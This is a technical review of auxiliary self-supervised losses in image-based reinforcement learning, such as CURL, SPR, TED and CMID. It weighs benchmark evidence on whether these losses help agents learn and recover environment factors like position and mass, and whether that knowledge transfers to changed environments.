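- Six matched two views of the same image. They included CURL, two variants of CURL that also used the output of the actor or the critic, and three losses without negative examples.
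- Two asked the network to recognise a transformation, namely how far an image had been rotated or whether two successive images had been swapped.
- Two reconstructed the image, one of them from a partly masked copy.
- Nine predicted some parts of a single step from others. A step consists of the current state, the action, the reward and the next state, and one such loss predicted the next state's representation from the current one and the action.

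Li and colleagues trained each agent for 100,000 steps on six DeepMind Control tasks, with ten runs per task. They took the interquartile mean of the runs, which is the average of the middle half, and combined the tasks into a relative score:

S(A) = Σₑ [IQM(A, e) − meanₑ] / sdₑ.

Here A is the agent, e is the task, and meanₑ and sdₑ are the mean and standard deviation across all agents on that task. The formula stops a task with high scores from dominating the total. It also makes an agent's score depend on which other agents are in the comparison, so the scores are better for ranking agents than for measuring how far apart they are.

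None of the 19 variants beat RAD or DrQ. Eleven did not improve on the simplest fair baseline, SAC with random crops from images of 100 by 100 pixels. Two of these, a view-matching loss called SimSiam and the test for swapped images, did worse than SAC with no augmentation, so adding the loss cancelled the benefit of the crops. The other eight variants did improve on the simple baseline, so the losses may still be useful, but a well-chosen augmentation achieved at least as much.

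RAD and the two plain-crop baselines differ only in the augmentation, yet their scores differed noticeably. On the cheetah task, Li and colleagues found that the score rose and then fell as they made the crop stronger. An auxiliary loss can therefore look better or worse depending on how carefully the experimenter tuned the baseline's crops.

One could object that the losses needed tuning too, or that they work only in combination. Li and colleagues addressed this with an automatic search over weighted sums of losses,

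L_combo = Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ,

in which the search chose the weights wᵢ and the strength of the augmentation. The algorithm, particle swarm optimisation, tries many settings at once and moves each of them towards the best found so far. To score a setting, they trained five agents with it and took the interquartile mean.

The first search used the cheetah task alone. Its best combinations of losses also worked on the other tasks and did better overall than any single loss, but not as well as DrQ. A second search, on six tasks together, produced a combination that ranked slightly above RAD but still below DrQ. The best combination varied by task, as this one had the highest score of any agent on walker and reacher but did worse on cheetah and cartpole than the combinations from the first search.

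The pattern was different in tests on seven Atari games, with 20 runs of each. Augmenting the images for the reinforcement-learning loss made Efficient Rainbow worse. A version of DrQ that used CURL's augmentation also did worse than Efficient Rainbow, although the original DrQ, with its own augmentation, had beaten it on 26 games. Several losses did better than CURL, but only image reconstruction clearly improved on Efficient Rainbow, an advantage it had not shown on the control tasks. A combination of losses that the search found on Frostbite improved scores on only two games, including Frostbite.

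Li and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to move its tip to a target as fast as possible. The arm learned no effective policy without augmentation. SAC with plain random crops did best, ahead of CURL, DrQ and the combination from the cheetah search. The team concluded that no loss or augmentation was best in every environment.

Crops alone produced gains at least as large as CURL's, which is strong evidence that CURL's large early gains on control tasks did not come mainly from better knowledge of the environment's factors. The comparison is weaker evidence about SPR, because its prediction losses covered a single step, whereas SPR predicts five.

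### A search for better losses

*Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* reaches a more favourable conclusion about auxiliary losses. It defines a loss by selecting some elements of a short sequence of states, actions and rewards as the source and others as the target. The encoder then learns to predict the target from the source. With sequences of up to ten steps and several measures of error, there are about 7.5 × 10²⁰ possible losses.

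An evolutionary algorithm searched this space. In each generation, it trained an agent with each of 100 candidate losses, kept the best quarter and altered or recombined them. The search ran separately on the cheetah, reacher and walker tasks, with a budget of 16,000 GPU hours for each. Each candidate was trained only once, so some could have scored well by luck. To reduce this risk, the final step retrained five top candidates from the cheetah search on all three tasks and picked the best.

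The winner starts from one state and the next three actions. It predicts the representations of the following two states and two rewards:

L_aux = ‖h(g(sₜ₊₁), aₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₃) − (rₜ, rₜ₊₁, ḡ(sₜ₊₂), ḡ(sₜ₊₃))‖,

where g is the encoder, ḡ is its slowly changing copy and h is the prediction network. This is close to SPR with reward prediction added. On the three control tasks that played no part in the search, it scored 872, 815 and 862 after 100,000 steps, against 767, 582 and 769 for CURL. It also beat CURL and DrQ on Atari.

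These results show that CURL was far from the best possible loss, and the Atari result suggests that prediction can provide benefits beyond those of augmentation. They do not overturn Li and colleagues' finding on control tasks, because the main comparison on those tasks did not include RAD or DrQ.

*Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* also takes all the losses tried in the search and compares the average score of those that contain a certain prediction with the average of those that do not. The table gives the difference in points, and an asterisk marks differences that are statistically significant at the 5% level. In the last column, the agent received positions and velocities as numbers instead of images.

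| Part of the loss | Cheetah, images | Reacher, images | Walker, images | Cheetah, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next state from the state and action | +1 | +28* | +22 | +94* |
| Predict the reward from the state and action | −31* | +38* | −8 | −33* |
| Infer the action from two successive states | −76* | +3 | +30* | −109* |
| Predict a state's representation from the state itself | +42* | +71* | +14 | −50* |

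Predicting the reward helped on reacher and hurt on cheetah, while inferring the action helped on walker and hurt badly on cheetah. Predicting the next state was the most dependable of the four losses, though it did worse, not significantly, on a task with a four-legged robot. On all six tasks in the analysis, losses that predicted many states from few did better on average than losses that predicted few from many. Because the evolutionary algorithm kept generating new losses from its best candidates, the losses are not a random sample, and these differences may partly reflect other features the successful losses shared.

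### Latent prediction in recent agents

Several strong recent agents predict their own later representations. One of them, MR.Q (Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025), also predicts the reward and whether the episode will end. Liu and colleagues reran MR.Q on 28 DeepMind Control tasks with image input. After 500,000 steps, its average score was 599, compared with 510 for DrQ-v2, an improved DrQ that relies on augmentation. The two agents differ in many other ways, so this gap doesn't show how much predicting later representations helps.

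An ablation, which means removing one component and retraining the agent, gives a better estimate. Liu and colleagues did this with their own agent, which combines self-prediction with predictions of the next image and of the total reward over the next few steps. It has two small linear layers, called adapters, so that self-prediction can improve the encoder without requiring the encoder's output to minimize that loss directly. The second score in the table is each agent's improvement over random play divided by DrQ-v2's improvement on the same task.

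| Agent | Average raw score | Average relative to DrQ-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete agent | 626 | 5.05 |
| Without self-prediction | 608 | 2.62 |
| Without next-image prediction | 615 | 4.29 |
| Without short-term reward prediction | 613 | 4.60 |
| With self-prediction but no adapters | 597 | 3.73 |

Removing self-prediction lowers the raw score by only 18 points, about 3%, but nearly halves the relative score. An agent with self-prediction but no adapters has a lower raw score than one without self-prediction (597 against 608) but a higher relative score (3.73 against 2.62).

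The relative score gives great weight to tasks on which DrQ-v2 barely learns. On the humanoid walking task, DrQ-v2 scored 2 out of 1,000 and the complete agent scored 15. If random play scored 1, the complete agent's relative score would be 14. This task alone would then add 0.5 to the average relative score across 28 tasks, while the 13-point gain would add less than half a point to the average raw score. Neither measure is wrong, but a claim that self-prediction "doubles performance" would depend mostly on results from the hardest tasks. The gains on those tasks became substantial with more training. After two million steps, the complete agent scored 316 on the walking task, compared with 48 for MR.Q and 19 for DrQ-v2.

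On Atari, the newer agents had less of an advantage. Liu and colleagues report mean human-normalised scores of 0.90 for MR.Q, 0.81 for their own agent and 0.66 for SPR. The order reversed on the interquartile mean, with SPR at 0.43, their agent at 0.42 and MR.Q at 0.40.

Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, tested self-prediction in a different kind of agent, REPPO, which learns only from data that its current policy has just collected. When REPPO collected about 131,000 steps at a time, removing self-prediction made little difference on average. With about 33,000 steps at a time, removing it hurt performance more clearly. Both results are averages, and the loss was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others.

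Voelcker and colleagues conjecture that self-prediction helps the value network retain information when the reward provides little, and interferes when the reward is already a sufficient guide. They advise practitioners to test the loss on their own task. The conjecture is plausible, but they did not test it by varying how informative the reward is.

*R2R2* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added self-prediction to SimbaV2, one of the strongest agents for simulated robots. On 11 tasks, with scores scaled so that SimbaV2 averaged 1.00, adding self-prediction raised the average to 1.16. When the agents made 20 updates per step of experience instead of one, the averages were 1.20 without self-prediction and 1.34 with it. Adding the loss also meant adding an encoder and feeding its output to the actor and critic, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the larger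 network.

Together, these results suggest that the benefit of latent prediction doesn't come from augmentation alone. Latent prediction helps on average in several modern agents, including some that don't use images. The size of the benefit depends on the task, the amount of data, the rest of the agent and how one averages the scores.

### Why scores cannot identify the cause

If an auxiliary loss raises an agent's score, the agent may have learned more about the position, velocity or mass of objects, but the loss can also help in other ways.

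Auxiliary losses have also improved agents that receive the true positions and velocities as numbers and so don't need to recover them from pixels. In *Automated Auxiliary Loss Search*, after a million steps, SAC with such inputs scored 7 out of 1,000 on keeping a humanoid standing and 2 on making it walk. With the loss from the image-based search, the scores were 286 and 299. Song and colleagues also found improvements working mainly with low-dimensional states, and their version of SimbaV2 still passed the original state directly to the actor and critic. In both cases, the loss may have put the information into a more usable form or made training easier in a way that has little to do with particular factors.

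One way to make training easier is to supply gradients when rewards are rare, the benefit that Shelhamer and colleagues had in mind. Imagine that the agent pushing a ball gets a reward only when the ball reaches the goal, and that it hasn't yet succeeded. Every reward so far is zero. If the Q network outputs zero for every observation, its loss is

(0 − [0 + γ · 0])² = 0,

so the reinforcement-learning loss gives the encoder nothing to learn from. A self-prediction loss can still train the encoder on every push. It might teach the encoder the ball's velocity, which would support the usual explanation. It might also just produce varied features from which the Q network can learn quickly once a reward arrives. The learning curve could look the same in both cases.

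An auxiliary loss may also preserve plasticity, the network's ability to keep learning from new data. A value network's representations can lose variety as it trains on its own changing estimates, but states it represents similarly early on may later require different actions. Voelcker and colleagues cite earlier work in which auxiliary losses reduced this loss of variety.

Song and colleagues measured the effective rank of the representations, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. They studied TD7, an agent that already uses self-prediction, and found that its effective rank fell steadily on a humanoid task when it made 20 updates per step, so self-prediction alone does not always prevent a loss of variety. When they added a penalty that keeps each coordinate varying and discourages coordinates from duplicating one another, the rank stayed high and the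 average score across the 11 tasks rose from 1.02 to 1.24. The penalty does not target mass, velocity or any other factor, so a more varied representation can apparently help regardless of what it encodes. A higher rank is not always better, though. With one update per step, the penalty lowered the rank on another humanoid task from 76.5 to 65.0, while the average score across all tasks rose slightly.

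The loss may also help by steadying the training of the value function. The targets in the Q loss depend on the network's own estimates, which are noisy early in training. Liu and colleagues included short-term reward prediction in their agent to provide a less noisy target, since it uses only rewards the agent has received. Removing it lowered the score by 13 raw points, not much less than the 18 lost by removing self-prediction. They did not test whether the gain came from steadier training or from better features.

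An agent that improves early gathers better data, so a small initial advantage from any source can grow into a large difference in final score.

Li and colleagues found that a loss did not raise the score, but the encoder may still have learned more about the environment from it. The encoder may already have learned everything the task required from the reinforcement-learning loss, in which case extra information would not affect the score. Standard control tasks also keep the robot's mass and the floor's friction the same in every episode. An agent can adapt to one fixed value without representing it as a variable, so these benchmarks do not reward agents for distinguishing light objects from heavy ones.

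## Evidence from performance in changed environments

An agent can score well in its training environment by memorising it. If an auxiliary loss helps an agent represent position, mass or friction as variables, the agent should perform better when those variables change. Researchers check this by training agents in a limited set of environments and testing them in others.

### How the tests work

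*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) defines the problem as training an agent on a set of environments drawn from some distribution, then testing it on different environments from the same distribution. In a zero-shot test, the agent does no further learning. In an adaptation test, it continues to learn, and the experimenter measures how quickly its score recovers. The generalisation gap is the training score minus the zero-shot test score.

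A changed environment can test an agent on new combinations of familiar factor values or on values absent from training. Suppose that every light ball in training was red and every heavy ball blue. A lightweight blue ball is then a new combination, and an agent that judges mass by colour will push it too hard. A green ball has a new colour, and a ball twice as heavy as any in training has a new mass. Even if the encoder represents that mass exactly, the policy must extrapolate, because it was never trained to push a ball that heavy. Failure on new values is therefore weak evidence that the encoder missed the factor.

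The most common benchmark is Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. New levels differ in layout, objects, backgrounds and colours all at once, so a better test score doesn't show which factor the agent handled better.

### Three losses on one agent

Anand and colleagues started from MuZero, an agent that plans by learning to predict future rewards, values and actions. They added one of three losses: a contrastive loss across time, SPR's self-prediction loss or image reconstruction. The first two used MuZero's transition model, so their predictions took the agent's actions into account. None of the agents used augmentation, which rules out the main confound in the early benchmark results.

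Each agent trained on 30 million frames per game. The table gives the average score on training levels, then on new levels, scaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest reference scores for each game.

| Training levels | MuZero | With contrastive loss | With SPR | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 / 0.07 | 0.76 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.09 | 0.76 / 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.72 / 0.29 | 0.76 / 0.46 | 0.79 / 0.40 | 0.82 / 0.47 |
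| 500 | 0.72 / 0.50 | 0.78 / 0.63 | 0.79 / 0.64 | 0.75 / 0.57 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 / 0.68 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.93 / 0.93 |

With 500 training levels, the contrastive and SPR losses raised MuZero's test score from 0.50 to 0.63 and 0.64, and every run with either loss beat every run without one. The results for other numbers of levels come from only one or two runs per agent. With 10 levels, the losses hardly helped on new levels. With unlimited levels, there was almost no gap between training and test scores, yet the losses still raised the test score by 0.12 to 0.25, so much of their benefit must come from learning the games better in general. More varied training also helped as much as any loss, raising plain MuZero's test score from 0.50 with 500 levels to 0.68 with unlimited levels.

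Some of the benefit seems to be specific to new levels. At 500 levels, the generalisation gap fell from 0.22 to 0.15 with either the contrastive loss or SPR. When Anand and colleagues compared agents at points where their training scores were equal, those with an auxiliary loss generally did better on the test.

Results for individual games show both effects. These are the training and test scores for five games with 500 training levels:

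| Game | MuZero | With SPR |
|---|---|---|
| Chaser | 0.28 / 0.24 | 0.89 / 0.89 |
| Plunder | 0.38 / 0.17 | 0.97 / 0.91 |
| Climber | 0.72 / 0.42 | 0.94 / 0.83 |
| Jumper | 0.75 / 0.32 | 0.90 / 0.73 |
| Dodgeball | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.42 / 0.41 |

On Chaser, plain MuZero never learned the training levels well, so SPR's large gain there is weak evidence about generalisation. On Jumper, MuZero learned the training levels but did badly on new ones, and SPR cut the gap between them from 0.43 to 0.17. On Dodgeball, SPR made the agent much worse on both training and new levels. The first four games and a fifth, Miner, account for all of SPR's average gain on the test. The average fell slightly across the other eleven.

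Anand and colleagues looked for the reason by training a separate decoder to redraw the game from the agent's internal state, without letting the decoder's training alter that state. On Chaser, plain MuZero kept precise information about the character's position only for the current step. With the reconstruction loss, the agent could also predict the position several steps ahead. This is consistent with the loss helping the agent track a relevant factor, but the comparison consists of example images from two games and does not include the contrastive or SPR loss.

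A better model could also raise the score just by improving MuZero's planning. To test whether this explained the gain, the team built a Q-learning agent that learned a similar model but did not plan with it. Adding reconstruction raised this agent's test score from 0.45 to 0.54, so better planning is not the whole explanation.

### New tasks in familiar surroundings

If auxiliary losses teach an agent the factors of its environment, they should be especially useful when only the reward changes. A robot arm that has learned to represent the positions of its gripper and nearby objects could use the same representation to pick up, push or open things.

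*Deep Reinforcement and InfoMax Learning* (Mazoure, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2020) starts from the premise that rewards often change while the dynamics stay much the same. Its method, DRIML, uses InfoNCE, a contrastive loss, to train the agent to pick out the true observation k steps later, given the present observation and action. One version adjusts k according to how predictable the agent's next actions are. Mazoure and colleagues expected this training to give the agent "a better understanding of the underlying factors of the environment". They report that DRIML sped up adaptation in a version of Ms. Pac-Man with a changing task and improved scores on Procgen, where the agents trained on 500 levels in a fixed order. Neither result measures whether the agents recovered those factors.

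Anand and colleagues tested transfer between rewards more directly on Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. They trained agents on 10 or 45 tasks and tested them on new ones. The table gives median success rates over two or three runs.

| Test | MuZero | With contrastive loss | With SPR | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training tasks | 97.6% | 78.1% | 82.5% | 97.8% |
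| New tasks, zero-shot | 26.5% | 17.0% | 17.8% | 25.0% |
| New tasks, after more training | 94.1% | 60.0% | 51.3% | 97.5% |
| 45 training tasks | 77.2% | 57.5% | 54.4% | 74.9% |
| New tasks, zero-shot | 17.7% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 18.5% |
| New tasks, after more training | 76.7% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 81.7% |

The contrastive and SPR losses lowered zero-shot success in both tests and also lowered success on the training tasks, so the problem was not confined to transfer. Reconstruction made little difference to zero-shot success but did somewhat better after further training.

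These results are evidence against the claim that latent prediction reliably gives an agent reusable knowledge of its environment, but they do not show that the encoder failed to represent the relevant positions. Even an agent that represents every object exactly has to find out which movement the new task rewards. Anand and colleagues suggest that this exploration may be the main obstacle, and they also note that the training data may cover too little of what the new tasks require.

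### Ignoring a factor and recovering it

On Procgen, an agent can often transfer better by ignoring what changes between levels. Suppose the test changes only the background colour C, which doesn't affect the best action. An encoder could discard the colour, so that I(C; Z) = 0, and the policy would act the same whatever the background. Another encoder could record the colour perfectly, so that I(C; Z) = H(C), and a policy that ignored it would get the same score. A transfer score alone therefore can't distinguish an encoder that is invariant to colour from one that has recovered it.

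Nafi and Hsu (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to Augmentation-based Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, offer a clear example of a loss that aims only at invariance. Their method, RAIR, alters an image o to produce õ and makes the two representations point in the same direction:

L = 1 − cos(φ(o), φ(õ)).

Nafi and Hsu's RAIR uses no negative examples, target encoder or prediction layers, and relies on the reinforcement-learning loss to prevent collapse. If the alteration changes colours, the encoder can lower the auxiliary loss by discarding colour, but recording other factors does not lower it further.

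PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, was trained with RAIR on 200 levels of each Procgen game and tested on the full range of levels. The comparison methods include SODA, which like RAIR matches views without negative examples, and DrAC, which uses altered images to steady the policy and value estimates but has no loss on the representation. In the table, plain PPO scores 100.

| Alteration | DrAC | CURL | SODA | RAIR |
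|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 136.0 | 125.1 | 131.8 | 134.0 |
| Colour change | 119.3 | 138.3 | 129.8 | 140.4 |
| Greyscale | 95.0 | 141.1 | 136.8 | 130.9 |
| Covering part of the image | 109.2 | 119.0 | 113.2 | 127.4 |

RAIR improved on PPO by 27% to 40%, and it beat CURL with three of the four alterations. DrAC did slightly better than all three representation losses with crops, much as plain augmentation had matched them on control tasks, but a representation loss did better than DrAC with each of the other alterations. Since RAIR gets these gains from a loss that rewards only invariance, CURL's similar gains on Procgen are not good evidence that it recovers factors.

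Other methods compare situations across levels to determine what the agent can ignore. *Cross-Trajectory Representation Learning for Zero-Shot Generalization in RL* (2021) introduces CTRL, which uses clusters to relate experience from different trajectories. The paper compares CTRL on Procgen with PPO, CURL and several losses based on behavioural similarity, after only 8 million training steps. Anand and colleagues cite DRIML and CTRL as earlier evidence that self-supervision helps agents generalise to new levels. But a loss that groups situations by behaviour can help agents generalise by discarding whatever distinguishes levels that call for similar behaviour.

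Deciding which situations are similar is difficult. Mazoure, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Zero-shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Similarity Functions*, give an example from Climber. Two levels had nearly the same underlying state and value throughout, but the same trained policy took very different sequences of actions in each. A loss that groups observations by their future actions would therefore separate these levels.

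The choice of negatives can also produce invariance. *DRIBO* (2021) describes a contrastive method whose negatives include other moments from the same episode. These negatives share any static feature of the scene with the matching example, so encoding that feature does not help lower the loss. Discarding it is useful if it is part of the background, but would be harmful if it were the only clue to the ball's mass.

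An agent cannot succeed by discarding a factor that is relevant to its task. If light and heavy balls need different pushes and the test swaps their colours, a successful agent must be getting information about mass from something other than colour. Such tests can therefore provide better evidence of recovery than tests with new backgrounds.

### TED: giving each factor its own coordinate

Some auxiliary losses aim to keep factors and store them separately. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, train a classifier to decide whether two representations come from consecutive moments. Their method, TED, gives it three kinds of pairs:

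- two consecutive observations from one episode;
- two non-consecutive observations from one episode;
- two observations from different episodes.

Pairs from one episode encourage the encoder to record what changes during play, such as an object's position. Pairs from different episodes also encourage it to record what stays fixed within an episode, such as a colour. TED therefore encourages the encoder to keep an irrelevant colour that RAIR would encourage it to drop.

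The classifier's form is meant to separate the factors. For representations z and z′ with n coordinates, it computes

y = c + Σᵢ [ |kᵢzᵢ + k′ᵢz′ᵢ + bᵢ| − (mᵢzᵢ + dᵢ)² ],

where everything except z and z′ is a learned parameter. Each term in the sum uses only one coordinate of the representation. If a coordinate mixes position with colour, a change in one can cancel a change in the other, and no term can combine two coordinates to undo the mixture. The encoder can make the classifier's job easier by giving each factor its own coordinate. The loss is the usual one for a yes-or-no classifier,

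L = −α [ 2l · ln σ(y) + (1 − l) · ln(1 − σ(y)) ],

where l is 1 for consecutive pairs and 0 for the others, σ turns y into a probability and α sets the weight of the loss. The factor of 2 makes up for there being twice as many non-consecutive pairs.

Dunion and colleagues added TED to RAD and to SVEA, an agent that learns from both altered and unaltered images. They trained the agents on robot tasks whose colours varied within a narrow range, then switched to unseen colours and let the agents continue learning. On many tasks, the agents with TED kept their scores immediately after the switch. On others, they lost some performance but recovered faster than CURL, DrQ and the same agents without TED. PPO with TED also recovered better than plain PPO on two Procgen games, where relevant factors changed too.

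An agent can perform poorly when colours change even if its representation gives colour its own coordinate. Suppose the policy's output is the ball's position plus half the colour coordinate. If training colours lie between 0 and 0.1, colour shifts the action by at most 0.05, which may be too little for training to correct. A test colour of 1 shifts it by 0.5. The agent can then recover by reducing a single weight, whereas it would need to make many changes if the representation mixed colour into every coordinate. Dunion and colleagues give a similar explanation for the initial drops they observed.

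They also measured disentanglement directly, using pairs of observations that share the value of one factor and differ at random in the others. For each coordinate, they summed the absolute differences over 32 pairs. A linear classifier then predicted from these sums which factor the pairs shared, and its accuracy is the score.

| Task and base agent | Base agent | With TED | CURL |
|---|---|---|---|
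| Cartpole, RAD | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Finger, RAD | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Robot reaching, RAD | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Cartpole, SVEA | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Walker, SVEA | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Robot reaching, SVEA | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

CURL's two disentanglement scores for the same task differ because its encoder was matched in size to the base agent's. TED raised its base agent's score every time. CURL scored higher than TED on finger and on the second cartpole test, but TED still recovered faster from the change in colours. Agents with higher disentanglement scores therefore did not reliably transfer better.

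This may be partly because the measure can reward entangled representations. The encoder from the earlier example stores position x and velocity v as x + v and x − v. If the pairs share x, both coordinates differ by the difference in v, and if they share v, both differ by the difference in x. When x varies over a much wider range than v, a linear classifier can tell the two cases apart by the size of the differences, so the mixed code gets a perfect score.

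An ablation also suggests that separating factors explains only part of TED's benefit. Dunion and colleagues replaced TED's special classifier with an ordinary linear one, which can mix coordinates freely. Transfer on cartpole was worse than with full TED but better than with RAD alone, so learning which observations follow one another evidently helped even without the pressure to separate factors.

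In his master's thesis, *Disentangling Latent Representations in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Haket (2025) replaces TED's fixed formula for each coordinate with a small neural network and allows other choices of non-consecutive pairs. He reports better generalisation in several environments, though the best choice of pairs depends on the task.

### CMID: factors that occur together in training

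TED assumes that factors vary independently, but in practice they often don't. The same group addressed this with its next method, described in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, 2023). They gave each simulated robot two slightly different bodies, A and B, that require different control. In training, body A was blue and body B was green 95% of the time, with the colors swapped the other 5% of the time.

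With equal numbers of A and B, the body and the colour share about 0.71 bits of information. Two coordinates that recorded them perfectly would share just as much, so a loss that forced all coordinates to be independent would penalise the correct answer. The new loss, CMID, instead minimises

I(zₜⁿ; zₜ⁻ⁿ | zₜ₋₁ⁿ, aₜ₋₁)

for each coordinate n, where zₜ⁻ⁿ stands for all the other coordinates and aₜ₋₁ is the previous action. This is the information that the other coordinates add about coordinate n once its previous value and the action are known. If coordinate n records colour, which is fixed during an episode, its previous value already determines its present one. The coordinate for the body then adds nothing, and the penalty is zero despite the correlation.

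CMID estimates this quantity with a second network, the discriminator. To create a fake representation, CMID keeps coordinate n and takes the other coordinates from a different moment when coordinate n's previous value and the previous action were similar. The discriminator learns to tell real representations from fakes, and the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable.

After training, Dunion and colleagues either removed the correlation or reversed it, so that body A was usually green. They added CMID and TED to SVEA and also tested DrQ and CURL. The table gives zero-shot scores out of 1,000, averaged over five training runs.

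| Test | SVEA | With CMID | With TED | DrQ | CURL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, reversed | 233 | 746 | 577 | 201 | 262 |
| Walker, reversed | 461 | 794 | 543 | 417 | 286 |
| Finger, reversed | 634 | 940 | 755 | 843 | 386 |
| Hopper, reversed | 686 | 826 | 624 | 532 | 306 |
| Average, reversed | 504 | 826 | 625 | 498 | 310 |
| Average, no correlation | 558 | 866 | 673 | 644 | 509 |

The averages allow a rough estimate of how much each agent depended on colour, because familiar pairings of body and colour made up 5% of episodes in the reversed test and 50% in the test without correlation. If an agent's score depends only on whether the pairing is familiar, CURL scored about 730 on familiar pairings and 290 on unfamiliar ones, while CMID scored about 910 and 820. CURL's loss does not train the encoder to separate body from colour, since either helps it match two crops of the same image.

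All four pairings occurred in training, so this tests rare combinations rather than new ones. In a further test on cartpole with 216 unseen colours, SVEA averaged 220 and CMID averaged 692.

CMID may do better because it recovers the body's shape. The bodies need different control and colour is misleading in the reversed test, so CMID's high scores there suggest that its policy uses some other information about the body. These scores are better evidence of recovery than transfer to a new background is. But CMID may not have recovered colour as a separate factor. Discarding colour would also satisfy the loss, because a coordinate that never changes shares no information with the others.

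Dunion and colleagues published no disentanglement score for CMID, because existing measures assume independent factors. In the TED experiments, however, they had handled dependent factors by assigning them at random when generating images for the measurement, and the same approach seems possible here. For CMID, they instead mapped which pixels most affected each coordinate. Some of CMID's coordinates responded mainly to pole length, which distinguishes the two cartpoles, while SVEA's coordinates responded to many features at once. These maps support the explanation, but they are illustrations from one task.

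One comparison complicates the link between recovery and transfer. The researchers used labels to train another version of the cartpole agent to predict the true factors from separate parts of its representation. This version did worse than CMID in both training and transfer, which they attribute to the added complexity of training the extra classifiers. If they are right, the training difficulty added by an explicit incentive to recover the factors can outweigh its benefit to transfer.

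### More varied experience as a rival explanation

An agent can also learn to ignore a misleading factor without an auxiliary loss. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in a small cross-shaped world, where the agent starts at the end of one of four arms and must reach the centre. Each starting point has its own background colour, so on the shortest paths the colour alone determines the best action. PPO solved all four training versions but failed when the background was white.

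If the agent also trains from the other three arms under each colour, every colour occurs with every best action, and the information that colour carries about the best action falls from two bits to zero. The agent doesn't need these extra states to solve the original four versions, but they act like augmented images because they show the same decision against different backgrounds. An agent that trained on them generalised to the white background.

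Weltevrede and colleagues turned this into a method called Explore-Go. At the start of each training episode, an exploration policy moves the agent for a random number of steps. The agent then tries to solve the task from there and learns only from that part of the episode. The method improved scores on new layouts in a world of four connected rooms, with both PPO and DQN, a standard Q-learning agent. It also helped in a first-person 3D maze, where training scores were about the same with and without it. These comparisons count the exploration steps, so the agents with Explore-Go learned from less data.

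Another method visited a larger share of the four-room world but generalised less well, and its value estimates were less accurate. Weltevrede and colleagues argue that visiting extra states helps most when the agent also learns accurate values for them, though they acknowledge that their experiments do not fully separate the effect of visiting more states from the effect of learning more accurate values.

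Auxiliary losses could improve transfer through the same mechanism, because they change the agent's behaviour and so the data it gathers. Some of the improvement would then come from more varied experience. The Procgen and colour experiments above don't rule this out, because each agent gathered its own data.

Training every agent on the same recorded data removes this possibility. Mazoure, Kostrikov and colleagues did so with 5 million steps of recorded play from 200 levels across the Procgen games. Their contrastive method, GSF, first estimates a chosen summary of what follows each observation, such as future rewards or actions. It then trains the encoder to give similar representations to observations with similar summaries. In their tests on the full range of levels, GSF did better than CURL, CTRL and the CQL agent they built it on.

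More varied experience cannot explain GSF's advantage in this comparison. Recovering the environment's factors is not the obvious explanation either, because GSF learns similar representations for any two observations with similar futures, even if the underlying objects differ. On Procgen, summarizing the future by rewards worked more consistently than summarizing it by actions, but actions worked better on robot tasks with changing backgrounds.

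## Evidence from decoding known factors out of trained agents

Probes can test whether a contrastive or predictive loss makes the factors easier to decode, and whether agents learn faster or generalise better when the factors are easier to decode. Few studies have tested both on agents that learn from reward.

### The SEGAR experiments

Hjelm and colleagues built the SEGAR simulator partly to find out whether an agent must identify factors such as position, velocity and mass to generalise. The experimenter chooses a probability distribution for each factor, and the simulator draws training and test tasks from these distributions. Some arenas contain only a ball and a goal, while others add objects such as magnets or tiles such as sand.

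A small network turns each object's factor values into a patch of coloured texture, so the images do not look like a real arena. A heavy ball looks different from a light one unless the experimenter leaves mass out. Hjelm and colleagues trained this network together with a second one that reconstructs the factors from the texture, so the image almost certainly contains the factor information.

PPO agents trained on different numbers of tasks, stopping when the score levelled off or after 1 million steps. They were then tested on 500 tasks from the same distribution.

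To measure what an encoder had captured, they froze it and trained a small classifier on pairs, each made up of a representation and a full list of factor values. In some pairs, both came from the same moment. In others, the factor values came from a different moment, and the classifier had to tell the two cases apart. If the representation carries no information about the factors, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy is 50%. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the best possible accuracy is

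½ + ¼ Σ |p(z, f) − p(z)p(f)|,

where the sum runs over all combinations of a representation z and factor values f. The accuracy therefore rises as the two become more dependent on each other.

Hjelm and colleagues found no relationship between this information score and performance for plain PPO. They then removed mass from the images, so that agents could infer it only from a stack of frames, and trained agents with and without stacking. Agents with higher information scores tended to have smaller generalisation gaps when mass was visible, but larger ones when it was hidden.

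Finally, they added the CURL and SPR losses. SPR agents with higher information scores seemed to have better generalisation gaps, but only in measurements on training tasks. In evaluation, agents with either loss were much like plain PPO agents. None of the apparent trends was statistically significant.

### Why the SEGAR result is inconclusive

The experiments could detect at least one influence on generalisation. Across all environments together, the generalisation gap grew as the factor values in the test tasks moved further from those in the training tasks (p = 1.47 × 10⁻⁵). The weak point is therefore more likely to be the information score, which Hjelm and colleagues themselves say has high variance.

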